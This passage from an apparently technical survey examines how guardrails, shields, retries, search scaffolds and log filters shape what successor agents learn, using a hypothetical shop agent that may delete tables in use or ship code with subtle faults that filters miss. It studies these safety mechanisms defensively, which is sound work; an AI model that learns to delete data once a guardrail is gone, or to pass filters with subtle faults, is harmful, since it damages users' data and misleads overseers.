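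To find the cause, Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's activations in states where an action was valid with its activations in states where it wasn't. In agents trained with a mask, the two correlated at roughly 0.8 or higher. The mask had always ruled out invalid actions, so the network got no training signal for telling these states apart. When they also trained the network to predict which actions the mask would allow, the correlation fell to about 0.4, and an agent that used its own predictions as a mask scored 43.2 in Craftax.

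An agent trained with no mask scored 43.9, but unmasked training has a defect that masks avoid. In Craftax, the action "descend" works only on a staircase, and each failure elsewhere lowers the score the agent assigns to it. Because the same weights are used in every state, the score also falls for staircases the agent hasn't reached yet. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, when the agent first reaches a state where such an action is valid, its probability of choosing that action is at most $e^{-K}/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ grows with each update. In their experiment, the probability fell from 2.3% to less than 0.01% within 50 million frames, and the agent took a long time to recover.

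A developer who penalizes blocked commands should expect the model to avoid some harmless commands too. If training penalizes the shop's model for every attempt to delete the orders table, the model may also become unwilling to delete a leftover test table that someone might want removed.

### A shield in the snake game

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest comparison of training with and without a guardrail. It uses a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake wins by eating all its apples before its opponent does or by cutting the opponent off. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the guardrail, called a shield, computes the lowest probability of a collision that the agent could achieve over the next 15 steps for each exit from the next crossing. It then blocks every exit whose risk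 exceeds a threshold.

They trained four agents with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the values in the Q-learning described earlier. The agents received 10 points for an apple, 100 for a win, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss. One agent trained without a shield. Another had a strict shield that blocked any exit with a collision risk above 1%. The other two had shields that also subtracted 100 points for each blocked action, one with the same 1% threshold and one with a 50% threshold. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

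| Training | Average reward without a shield | Wins | Average reward with the shield | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.1 | 870 | 96.0 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 39.1 | 698 | 93.3 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 60.3 | 776 | 97.5 | 919 |
| Loose shield with penalty | 45.1 | 741 | 96.9 | 925 |

All four agents score between 93 and 98 with the shield on, so these results don't show which of them learned to avoid collisions. When the shield is removed, the agent trained behind the strict shield scores half as high as the agent trained without one. A company that evaluates its agents only in its own product sees only the equivalent of the shielded scores.

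The agent trained without the shield did better when both ran without it, because it had crashed many times in training and lost points each time. The shielded agent never lost points that way, so it could rate a dangerous corridor as highly as a safe one.

The penalty was meant to supply the missing experience, and with the strict shield it closed a little over half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that it didn't close the rest because the agent may find it harder to learn what to avoid from the shield's penalties than from crashes. A crash penalizes the move that caused it, whereas the shield penalizes moves that might lead to a crash several steps later.

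Each row's averages come from one trained policy, so luck in training may explain some of the differences. The pattern recurred in a second experiment with another map and rewards that favored eating apples over attacking. Agents trained behind a shield again crashed more often without it, though the strict shield with a penalty reduced the crashes considerably.

### When the shield helps the agent find the goal

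*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) came to a more hopeful conclusion. Its agents had to solve six small grid-world tasks while seeing only part of their surroundings, such as crossing a maze of hidden traps or reaching an exit without being caught by a faster robot. They were trained with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes. Some agents had a shield throughout and some never had one. A third group lost the shield after 1,000 episodes, and a fourth lost it gradually from that point, as the probability of applying it declined from 1 to 0.

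| Shield | Safety violations during learning | Safety violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the six tasks, agents that started behind a shield committed fewer violations than agents that never had one, the opposite of what happened in Snake. They also earned more reward after the shield was gone, and when it was removed gradually, they did about as well as agents that kept it.

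This is largely because these agents kept learning. Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield from a finished policy, whereas Carr and colleagues removed it during training, so their agents could still learn from the consequences. After a sudden switch-off, the agents learned from 1,867 violations, all of which happened with the shield off, because none can happen while it is on.

The tasks also differed in how easily an agent could find a reward. Snake gives points for every apple, so an unshielded agent soon learns something useful. In the grid worlds, most of the reward comes from reaching the goal, which an unshielded beginner seldom does. In the maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. In another task, unshielded agents ended up hiding in a corner, which earned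 −100, when the best possible result was +991. The shield therefore helped agents find the reward, and they kept what they had learned after the shield was removed. This makes the unshielded agents in Carr and colleagues' table a weak baseline, because they had learned little of the task, while the unshielded agent in Snake played well.

Gradual withdrawal probably worked better because it let a few forbidden actions through at a time. The agent lost points for those and could adjust while the shield still blocked most of the others. Researchers also withdraw hints and other support from language models gradually.

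The agents in the switch-off experiment still had a *state estimator* after the shield was removed. This program tracks which positions the agent might be in, given what it has seen so far. Carr and colleagues note that an agent trained with a state estimator can't run without it. They removed only the shield, so they didn't measure how the policy would perform without any scaffolding.

For the shop, this suggests that a developer could train the model behind the guardrail until it does the job well, then continue training it in a sandbox, where any lost tables would be copies, while withdrawing the guardrail. Deployment logs can't provide this second stage because the guardrail is on in every session.

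### The case for never removing the guardrail

Könighofer and colleagues concluded instead that the shield should stay on. Even the agent that had learned from its own crashes won more games with the shield than without it. Similarly, in Pranger and Könighofer's grid world, which has slippery tiles beside a lava pit, an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. If agents never become fully safe by themselves, it makes sense to train them for the job and rely on the guardrail for safety.

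The usual objection is that a guardrail gets in the way of learning and costs performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it doesn't have to. They define $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ as the set of actions in state $s$ after which the agent can still avoid failure forever. A *perfect* filter $\phi$ turns each proposed action $a$ into an executed action $\phi(s,a)$ and meets two conditions:

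$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The filter lets through only safe actions and never changes an action that was already safe. A policy that is always safe therefore gets the same reward with the filter as without it, so the best result with the filter is at least as good as that of the best safe policy. It can't be better, because every action the filter executes is safe. An algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment has thus also found the best safe behavior, provided the filter stays on.

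They tested this with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything. One of their filters simulates the result of each proposed action and allows the action only if the car could still stop safely afterward. With this filter, the car had no accidents during training in any of five runs, and it ended up earning at least as much reward as cars trained by standard methods.

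Training with the filter also teaches the policy to work with it. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had simulated four-legged robots play a touchdown game. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The policy trained with a filter won 76.5% of its games. They then gave the same filter, only for the matches, to policies trained in four other ways. These became safer, by up to 22.4 percentage points, but won only 40% to 54% of their games. In a version of the game with separate attackers and defenders, adding the filter cut one policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe moves, and the filter's constant corrections made them play worse.

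*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a task like the circling car's. The policy earned 19.2 when it trained through its filter and 9.0 when it didn't. A new policy trained through a filter from an earlier policy earned 18.5. A developer could therefore reuse one model's guardrail for its successor.

These robots seem to contradict the Snake results, where the agent trained without a shield did well as soon as it got one. The difference may be due to how the guardrails intervene. In Snake, the shield removed some exits, and the agent chose the best of those left, as it had learned to do in training. The robots' filters replaced the policy's movement with one it hadn't chosen, many times a minute, against an opponent trying to exploit any stumble. A coding agent that gets an error message and picks another command is more like the Snake agent, while a coding agent whose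 commands are silently rewritten is more like the robots.

The case for a permanent guardrail is strong when its assumptions hold. Oh and colleagues assume a perfect filter, a safe starting point, an environment whose rules don't change, and the same filter in training and in use. In practice, researchers can only approximate the filter for complex machines. Oh and colleagues also tried a filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety, and it let some accidents through. Wu and colleagues' robots broke a safety rule in 10% of their games. Zhang and colleagues kept a simulated humanoid out of a protected area in 99.95% of walking trials, but they state that their learned filter has no formal guarantee.

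The theorem also covers only what the agent and filter do together. Under the shop's guardrail, an attempted deletion and a question lead to the same outcome, so by this standard a model that always tries to delete the table is as optimal as one that always asks. Zhang and colleagues see it as an advantage that their policy optimizes only the task reward while the filter handles safety. In one of their test problems, the reward is highest at a point outside the safe region, so the policy is likely to go there if the filter fails. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues tested their own policies without the filter.

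### From games and robots to language models

The gradient calculation applies to any policy that chooses through a softmax, including a language model choosing tokens. If a scaffold blocks a command by masking tokens, and the trainer computes the update with the mask, the masked tokens get zero gradient at that step. Most guardrails for coding agents instead check the finished command, and what the successor learns from them depends on which action the log records.

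The size of the losses is much harder to generalize to language models. The game agents started as random networks and learned about walls and collisions only from their rewards. A language model has been trained on text about lost databases before it runs a command, and it may avoid most deletions for that reason. It can also read the guardrail's error message and might learn the rule behind it, whereas a masked agent gets no explanation. On the other hand, the snake had only a handful of exits, and the shield could assess them all. A coding agent can empty a table in many ways, so a model that has learned which commands the guardrail blocks may still delete the data with a different one.

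Removing other parts of a scaffold has had smaller effects in language models, as with Tang and colleagues' coding agent. But that agent lost tools and feedback that had helped it do its work, and a drop in success rate is weak evidence of how often an agent would do something destructive.

The assumptions behind a permanent guardrail also fit coding agents poorly. Pranger and Könighofer's tool computes a shield from a complete model of the environment, and so far it can handle only small environments. Nobody can write down every state of a company's servers. The car's filter was reliable because the car could always stop. A coding agent can stop and ask too, but stopping halfway through a database migration may leave the database broken.

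The requirement to keep the same guardrail is the hardest to meet, because the developer often doesn't control the guardrail. A company that runs a model only in its own product can train with its guardrail and keep it on, and the evidence from robots suggests that it should. If the company also sells the model through an API, the relevant results are those without the guardrail, and it needs to measure them before release.

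## Retries and search: learning from successes won with many attempts

When a scaffold lets an agent retry failed tasks, the logs contain successes that the model would often have missed on a single attempt. Some scaffolds go further and search, calling the model many times, dropping the results that look poor and building on the rest. A successor model trained on these successes may become better at the tasks, or it may still need the same number of attempts.

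### How retries change the log

Suppose a model completes a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails $k$ times in a row is $(1-p)^k$. A scaffold that allows up to $k$ attempts, and can tell when one has succeeded, therefore completes the task with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose the shop's agent receives 1,000 tasks, half easy ($p = 0.9$) and half hard ($p = 0.1$), and the scaffold allows five attempts at each. By the formula, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is more than 99.99% for an easy task and 41% for a hard one.

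| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Completed on the first attempt | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Completed within five attempts | 500 | 205 | 705 |
| Failed attempts along the way | about 60 | about 1,840 | about 1,900 |

The log shows a success rate of about 70%. A model that copies single attempts succeeds 50% of the time, which is the rate an operator will see after cutting the limit to one attempt.

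Retries also change which tasks the successes come from. Hard tasks supply 205 of the 705 successes, or 29%, compared with 10% when the agent has one attempt. This is useful because the successor trains on more solutions to difficult problems. However, the larger share depends on the scaffold stopping at the first success. If a developer runs all five attempts at every task and keeps each success, the expected yield is 2,250 easy solutions and 250 hard ones, so hard tasks again supply only 10%. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected data this way in *Orchard*, an open framework for training agents, running five attempts per task with larger teacher models and keeping every attempt that solved the task.

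The formula $1-(1-p)^5$ applies to one task at a time, so solving it for $p$ using the success rate across a whole log can give the wrong average. Setting it equal to 0.705 gives $p = 0.22$, less than half of the true average of 0.5. The estimate is too low because the easy tasks have almost no failures left to repair after the second attempt. If the log numbers the attempts, the average is the share of first attempts that succeeded.

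Measured retry curves show the same effect. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested a model on writing code that had to be correct and faster than a baseline. The model succeeded 53.3% of the time with one sample, 72.4% with two, 89.5% with four and 99.9% with sixteen. If every task had been equally hard, two samples would have given 78% and four 95%. The gap is much larger for the best model in Peng and colleagues' experiments, which solved 69.7% of SWE-bench Verified in a single run. With six attempts and a perfect way of picking the right one, it would have reached 82.4%, whereas equally hard tasks would have given 99.9%. This means that most of the tasks it failed in a single run were ones it failed in all six.

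The perfect picker in that calculation uses hidden test results, which a deployed scaffold doesn't have. When Peng and colleagues used a small trained model to choose among the six attempts, they scored 73.0%. So the benefit of retries also depends on how well the scaffold identifies a successful attempt, and a successor without the scaffold loses that check along with the extra attempts.

### What a model learns from successes alone

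The figure of 50% assumes that the successor copies good and bad attempts alike. Developers usually train on the successes only, which can do better. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this practice. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance that the old policy $\pi$ eventually succeeds after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be its average chance of success from $s$. A model that imitates the successful trajectories perfectly learns the policy

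$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Each action becomes more or less likely in proportion to how often it led to success.

Suppose the shop's agent has two approaches to a hard task. It takes approach A, which works 45% of the time, on 20% of its attempts. It takes approach B, which works 1.25% of the time, on the other 80%. Overall it succeeds 10% of the time, and 90% of its successes use A. A successor trained on those successes therefore chooses A 90% of the time and succeeds on 41% of such tasks in one attempt. The old model needed five attempts to reach that rate, so in this case training has given the successor the whole benefit of the retries.

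If A and B had both worked 10% of the time, the successor would have learned nothing. Russo gives an example with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A model that chooses between them at random succeeds on 50% of attempts, and after training on its successes it succeeds on 50.005%. That is 1% of the available improvement. In general, the relative gain at each decision is at least (σ/μ)², where σ is the standard deviation of the success rates and μ is their mean. For A and B, σ/μ is 1.75 and its square is 3.06, which matches the rise from 10% to 41%.

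Russo also proves that exact imitation of successes can't lower the success rate, though it may leave it unchanged. One reason the gain can be small is that some successes depend on luck. If an attempt succeeded because the network happened to be working, copying the agent's actions won't make the network work for the successor.

Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated rounds of exact success conditioning lead to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy took. Progress can be slow. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of the better option by 0.505/0.495, so the model needs about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time. An action that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. In practice, an action that never appears in a recorded success has the same problem, and 295 of the 500 hard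 tasks in the shop's log have no recorded success.

When each attempt starts afresh, a success on the fifth attempt is no different from a success on the first. Retries then change only how often each task appears in the data, and Russo's guarantee still applies to each task. This no longer holds when the agent learns from its earlier attempts.

### When the answer came from the failed attempt

Many scaffolds leave the failed attempt in the context so that the model can learn from it. If the developer then stores only the last attempt, the log shows an agent acting on knowledge it gained from attempts that are missing from the log.

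Suppose the agent has to name a shop's current orders table, which is "orders" in half of the shops it serves and "orders_v2" in the other half. In 200 of 1,000 sessions it looks up the name first and gets it right. In the other 800 it guesses, and half of the guesses are wrong. After a wrong guess, it gets an error because the table doesn't exist and retries with the other name, so all 1,000 sessions succeed.

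| What the successor trains on | How often it looks up the name | Success on its first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The last attempt in each session, with any failed attempt cut | 20% | 60% |
| Only sessions that succeeded on the first attempt | 33% | 67% |
| Whole sessions, with the failed guesses in the context but left out of the loss | 33% | 67% |

The cut log contains 800 examples in which the agent writes the correct name without looking. The successor can't determine which name is correct, so it guesses and is right half the time. Its first-attempt success rate is 60%, the same as its predecessor's, even though every example in the log succeeded. With training on whole sessions, the first-attempt result is the same as in the second row, but the successor also learns to switch names after an error.

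This is consistent with Russo's proof. Russo notes that the state may have to include the full history, because otherwise the record can leave out something that influenced the action. Cutting the failed attempt removes such an influence from the record.

Keeping failures in the context can hurt an agent's performance. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted invalid actions and their error messages into agents' histories. Success fell by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than it did with neutral text of the same length. Scaffold designers therefore have good reason to start each retry with a clean context. When they do, the new attempt can't have used the old one, so cutting the old one from the log does no harm. The developer needs to know whether retries started with a clean context before deciding what to cut.

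### Training one model to do the work of a search

Search scaffolds keep partial solutions, extend the promising ones and back out of dead ends, which can take dozens of model calls. Without the scaffold, a successor has to do all of this in one continuous output. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tests whether a model can learn to do that from the scaffold's records.

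They began with two tasks simple enough to train small models from scratch. In the first, the model writes a string of 64 brackets of four kinds and has to close each one in the right order. Such strings belong to a *Dyck language*. The second is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. Each task had a familiar version, used for training, and an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar bracket strings reversed the frequencies of the four kinds, and the unfamiliar Sokoban puzzles tended to need longer solutions.

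The base model was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers and 0.68 million parameters. It learned from correct solutions and then worked inside one of two scaffolds:

- *VGB* is a backtracking method. After each proposed step, it estimates the chance that the base model will finish correctly from there. If the chance was $V(s)$ before the step and is $V(s,a)$ after it, the scaffold takes the step back with probability $1 - V(s,a)/V(s)$, subject to a small minimum. It therefore takes back half of the steps that halve the chance of success.
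- *A\* search* keeps a list of positions and always continues from the one with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated distance to the goal. The base model narrows the search to the two moves it rates most likely in each position.

Gai and colleagues call the base model and its scaffold together the teacher. The students were transformers the same size as the base model, trained on the teacher's written records and tested without a scaffold. For VGB, the records included each backtrack and, in two of the four versions tested, the estimate that caused it.

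Students trained from scratch on the records did worse than the base model. Students that started as copies of the base model performed about as well as it did, well below the teacher. On Sokoban, the A\* teacher solved 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the unfamiliar ones, and no student of the same size came near that.

Gai and colleagues then looked for a flaw in the training. Using twenty times as many records barely changed the fine-tuned VGB student's performance, and more training steps added only a few points. Mixing in ordinary correct solutions undid the damage from training on the records alone, but didn't lift the student above the base model. The gap also remained when they varied the records' format and source puzzles.

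### Why a single pass may not be enough

Their proposed explanation is that a model can be capable of every step in a search but not of the whole search. They prove a version of this for the standard problem of deciding whether a route exists from one point to another on a map of $N$ points joined by one-way roads.

With a scaffold, the model only has to look up whether a road leads directly from one given point to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached, queries the model to find which roads lead on from them, adds the new points to the list and repeats. For $N$ points, this takes at most $N^2$ queries, and the scaffold only has to store a few marks for each point.

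Without the scaffold, the student has to read the whole map and give the answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, however large the map. The problems that such shallow computations can solve form a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The route problem is among the hardest in another class, $\mathsf{NL}$. Most experts believe that some problems in $\mathsf{NL}$ lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no student with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can solve the route problem on every map.

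The student is still within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ even if it writes out a little reasoning. If the number of tokens it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the number of different texts it could write grows only as a power of that length, so a shallow circuit could check all of them in parallel.

The theorem is about all possible maps as they grow without limit, so it doesn't imply that a particular model must fail on puzzles of a particular size. It also doesn't apply to students that reason at length, as many current language models do. The experiments are therefore the better guide to how far a given successor will fall short, but the theorem gives a reason to expect that more training data won't always help.

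### Larger students, simpler scaffolds and longer reasoning

Gai and colleagues narrowed the gap in three ways that made the student more capable relative to the scaffold, though each had limits.

With VGB, the largest students overtook the teacher on both versions of Sokoban. With A\*, students never caught up with the teacher, but larger students narrowed the gap from 65 percentage points to 13.

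On the bracket task, they also tried a simpler scaffold in place of VGB. Whenever a checker finds a mistake, it deletes the last four tokens and lets the model write them again. The student learned to request the deletion by writing a marker. On familiar strings it scored up to 97.0%, close to the 99.6% of a teacher with a perfect checker, but the base model alone already scored 94.7%. On unfamiliar strings the best students scored about 68%, compared with 87.3% for the teacher and 65.0% for the base model.

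This student still needs part of its scaffold, because a program has to delete the four tokens when the marker appears. Another student was trained only on records from familiar strings, made with a scaffold that corrected mistakes. Without that program to correct its own mistakes, it got only 13.3% of unfamiliar strings right, far worse than the base model.

Gai and colleagues tested longer reasoning with a three-layer transformer that evaluated arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, modulo 11. They trained it to write out the first $L$ steps of the calculation and then the answer. The scaffold drew 16 candidates for each step and kept one that a perfect checker approved. With the scaffold, accuracy was high for every $L$. Without it, accuracy jumped between $L = 18$ and $L = 19$, and matched the scaffolded accuracy only when the model had learned to write out nearly the whole calculation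 ($L = 19$ and $20$).

### Competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues repeated the test on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The scaffold arranges calls to the model in a tree. In each call at the bottom, the model attempts the problem independently. In every call above, it reads several solutions and writes a new one. The scaffold has no checker. The largest tree had four branches at each of three levels, for a total of 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls.

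The model alone solved about 31% of the 500 test problems, and the 85-call tree solved 43.6%. A student of the same size, trained on transcripts of runs that ended in a correct answer, solved about 36% at best in a single pass, keeping roughly two fifths of the scaffold's gain. For small trees, the student kept most of the gain. It didn't improve with the teacher as the trees grew, and the student's performance collapsed with trees three levels deep.

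Training more of the student's parameters added only about 2 points, but a student with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the teacher. Gai and colleagues conclude that the student needs a larger network. However, the larger model may also have already been better at mathematics, so this comparison doesn't show that it learned the search.

A search can also be too long to learn from. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model for proving theorems, gained clearly from a search tree of 40 calls but not from trees of five to seven calls. The full record of the 40-call tree was about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the length the model could process.

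Models can absorb some other procedures more easily. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to follow a simple machine for up to 25 steps, such as one that keeps a running total and starts again from zero when it reaches a limit. The models first wrote down every intermediate result, then trained on examples that left out more and more of them, and many learned to give the final result directly. A network can compute the results of these machines through a shortcut that needs far fewer layers than there are steps. But as the written steps were removed, accuracy fell on inputs from a different distribution, and Tsilivis and colleagues point to such shortcuts as a likely cause. A successor may therefore seem to have learned the scaffold's procedure but be less accurate when its tasks change.

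If the operator can keep the scaffold, the successor doesn't have to do the scaffold's work itself. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student imitated a larger system's best runs and passed 44% of 18 hard tasks with one attempt and 56% with three. A second student, whose training had made its answers less varied, did almost as well with one attempt but stopped improving as the number of attempts grew. *Interaction Scaling* recommends training by imitation, keeping the answers varied and running the student inside the scaffold. Varied answers are less useful to an operator who plans to allow only one attempt.

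### What the failed attempts contain

Training only on successes discards most of the agent's attempts. In the shop's example, the agent made about 2,600 attempts and failed about 1,900 of them, nearly all on hard tasks. According to *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026), developers routinely discard failed trajectories, even on benchmarks where most attempts fail.

The most valuable examples lost are those of the agent recovering from its own mistakes. Attempts that go well from start to finish contain few of these, so a successor model trained on such attempts learns little about what to do after a wrong edit or a misread file. The scaffold handled such errors by starting again, but without retries the model has to detect and repair them within the attempt.

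Simply adding failures to the training data doesn't teach recovery. *LEAF* (2026) describes a robot test in which the developers fine-tuned two control models on both successful and failed runs, labelled each run with its outcome, and asked for a success at test time. The robots became no better at recovering. This may be partly because the total amount of training was the same as for models trained only on successes, so the failures replaced good examples.

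Ding's own method reuses failed attempts. A trajectory that fails at one goal may correctly demonstrate another, so a language model rewrites the request to match what the agent achieved. If the shop's agent was supposed to free up disk space but only listed the largest tables, the model changes the request to one for that list. Processing 3,000 trajectories cost $2.98. The method saves useful data, but it presents failures as successes and doesn't show how to recover from them.

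*PALADIN* (2025) targets recovery directly. Its training examples mark the steps that correct a tool failure, and the training counts those steps a second time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual imitation loss on successful trajectories, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the same loss on the corrective steps only, and $\lambda$ is the extra weight on those steps. The trajectories must include both the failure and the repair, so logs with failed attempts removed won't work for this training. PALADIN also looks up similar past failures while the agent is running and applies the recorded remedy, so part of its ability to recover still depends on the scaffold.

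### Learning from the productive part of a failure

Peng and colleagues tried to separate the good steps in a failed attempt from the bad ones. Their collection for software repair contained 74,649 trajectories that solved the task and 32,536 that didn't. For each failure, the model that had produced it read the whole trajectory together with the test results. It then estimated, at a number of key steps, the probability $V(s_t)$ that the agent would solve the task from that point. They filled in the remaining steps by interpolation and gave each step the credit

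$$c_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A *rise segment* is a run of steps that each have a credit of at least 0.05. The student trained only on the actions inside these segments, with everything before them as context. The median segment was about two steps long. In a typical segment, the agent navigated the code, located the right file or worked out part of the cause.

To measure the effect, they trained one model on 32,000 successful trajectories and another on the same number of successes plus the segments from the failures. The first model scored 59.3% on SWE-bench Verified and the second scored 61.2%, a difference of about ten tasks out of 500. Some of the gain may come from the second model having more data, which a comparison with extra successful trajectories would have settled. Still, the result suggests that models can learn from failed attempts, which developers usually have already.

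However, the segments probably teach little about recovering from mistakes. In 98.9% of the failed trajectories, the estimated chance of success rose while the agent explored and then fell towards the end. If an agent made a mistake and repaired it, the estimate would fall and then rise again, but that pattern was rare. The method therefore teaches the successor how a good attempt begins. To find examples of repair, a developer has to look in sessions where the agent made a mistake and still succeeded, and keep the part containing the mistake.

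## Filters that decide which trajectories are kept

One way to filter a log is to keep only the successful attempts. Developers also drop sessions that contain malformed commands, that a safety check flagged, or that another model rated poorly. These filters remove bad examples, but they also change the mix of sessions that remain.

### Sessions that are missing for a reason

A log has *selection bias* when the chance of keeping an episode (one trajectory and its outcome) depends on how the episode ended or on something the log doesn't show. Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability that the agent and its scaffold produce trajectory $\tau$, and let $k(\tau)$ be the chance that this trajectory stays in the log. The kept data then follow

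$$P(\tau \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{P(\tau)\,k(\tau)}{\mathbb{E}[k]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[k]$ is the average of $k$ over all trajectories. If $k$ is the same for every trajectory, it cancels and the log only gets smaller. Otherwise, the successor imitates a mix of behavior that its predecessor never produced.

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. If a disk failure wipes a random 5% of the shop's sessions, the data are *missing completely at random*. If the company instead keeps every session from its American customers but only a random half of those from its European ones, and records the region, the data are *missing at random*. Within each region the lost sessions resemble the kept ones, so the developer can correct the imbalance by giving each European session twice the weight.

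Data are *missing not at random* when whether they are missing depends on the missing information itself, even after accounting for everything the log records. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sessions damage a user's data, and annoyed users delete 40 of those sessions from their history. Users also delete 95 of the other 950 sessions. The log then contains 865 sessions, 10 of them with damage, so the damage rate appears to be 1.2% instead of 5%, and collecting ten times as many sessions would not correct the error.

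### Outcomes that depend on someone's decision

Sometimes the episode stays in the log but its most important outcome is missing. Bail decisions are the standard example. Judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release a defendant, and each decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2018). The court learns whether a defendant would come back only if the judge releases them. This makes it hard to evaluate a predictive model, because the released defendants aren't a random sample of all defendants (Lakkaraju and colleagues, *The Selective Labels Problem*, 2017).

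For an agent, a guardrail or a human approver makes the equivalent decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as $Y = ZY^*$. In the shop, $Y^*$ is 1 if a deletion would destroy a table in use and 0 if it would do no harm, while $Z$ is 1 if the command runs and 0 if the scaffold stops it. A harmless deletion that ran and a disastrous one that the guardrail blocked both give $Y = 0$, so a developer can't tell them apart unless the log also stores $Z$.

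Storing $Z$ isn't enough if the person who decides knows more than the log contains. Suppose that in 100 sessions the agent proposes deleting a table whose name ends in "_old". In 60 of them the table is an abandoned copy, and in 40 the business still uses it. Nothing in the agent's context distinguishes the two cases, but the employee who approves commands knows which tables are in use and refuses those 40 deletions, so every deletion that runs is harmless. If the developer drops the refused sessions from the training data, the successor learns to delete any table with such a name. Without the employee, it deletes a table the business still uses in 40 of 100 such sessions.

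Statisticians call the employee's knowledge an *unobserved confounder*, because it affects both the decision and the outcome. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. Keeping the 40 refusals would at least warn the developer. When an approver makes different decisions in contexts that look identical, the log is probably missing something, and the successor should probably ask before it acts.

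Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The analyst takes the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known, and uses the model to select the riskiest of them to jail until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The analyst then compares how many defendants failed to return among those released under the model and those released by the stricter judge. The comparison is fair only if the judges see similar defendants.

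A company whose approvers differ in strictness could do something similar. If the most lenient approver allows 90% of proposed deletions and a strict one allows 60%, a new rule could reject a third of the deletions the lenient approver allowed. The company could then check whether the rest did less damage than those the strict approver allowed. But it would learn nothing about the 10% that the lenient approver refused, and it couldn't make this comparison at all if one guardrail applied the same rule in every session.

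Most other corrections assume that every case has some chance of entering the labeled data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the cases that people find easiest to reject never get a label. For an agent, those cases are the most obviously dangerous commands, so the log has the least evidence about the actions that matter most for safety.

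*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data collected under the old one. Running a blocked command in a sandbox avoids this difficulty when the question is whether the command would delete a table, but a sandbox can't easily reproduce what the approving employee knew about the business.

### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

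Suppose the shop's developer has 10,000 episodes and wants to filter out the faulty ones before training. Obvious faults, such as an edit that crashes the website, occur in 9% of episodes, and the filter catches 95% of them. Subtle faults, such as code that passes its tests but occasionally charges a customer twice, occur in 1% of episodes, and the filter catches 20% of them. It never rejects a clean episode.

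| | Before filtering | Removed | Kept | Share of kept episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean episodes | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 98.6% |
| Obvious faults | 900 | 855 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Subtle faults | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.9% |
| All episodes | 10,000 | 875 | 9,125 | 100% |

The share of faulty episodes falls from 10% to about 1.4%, almost entirely because the filter removes episodes with obvious faults. Episodes with subtle faults only fall from 1% to 0.9% of the data, so their share of all faulty episodes rises from a tenth to about two thirds (80 of 125).

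The formula for the pruned log extends to several types of fault. If type $i$ has frequency $q_i$ and the filter catches a share $g_i$ of such faults, its frequency in the kept data is

$$\frac{q_i(1-g_i)}{1-\sum_j q_j g_j}.$$

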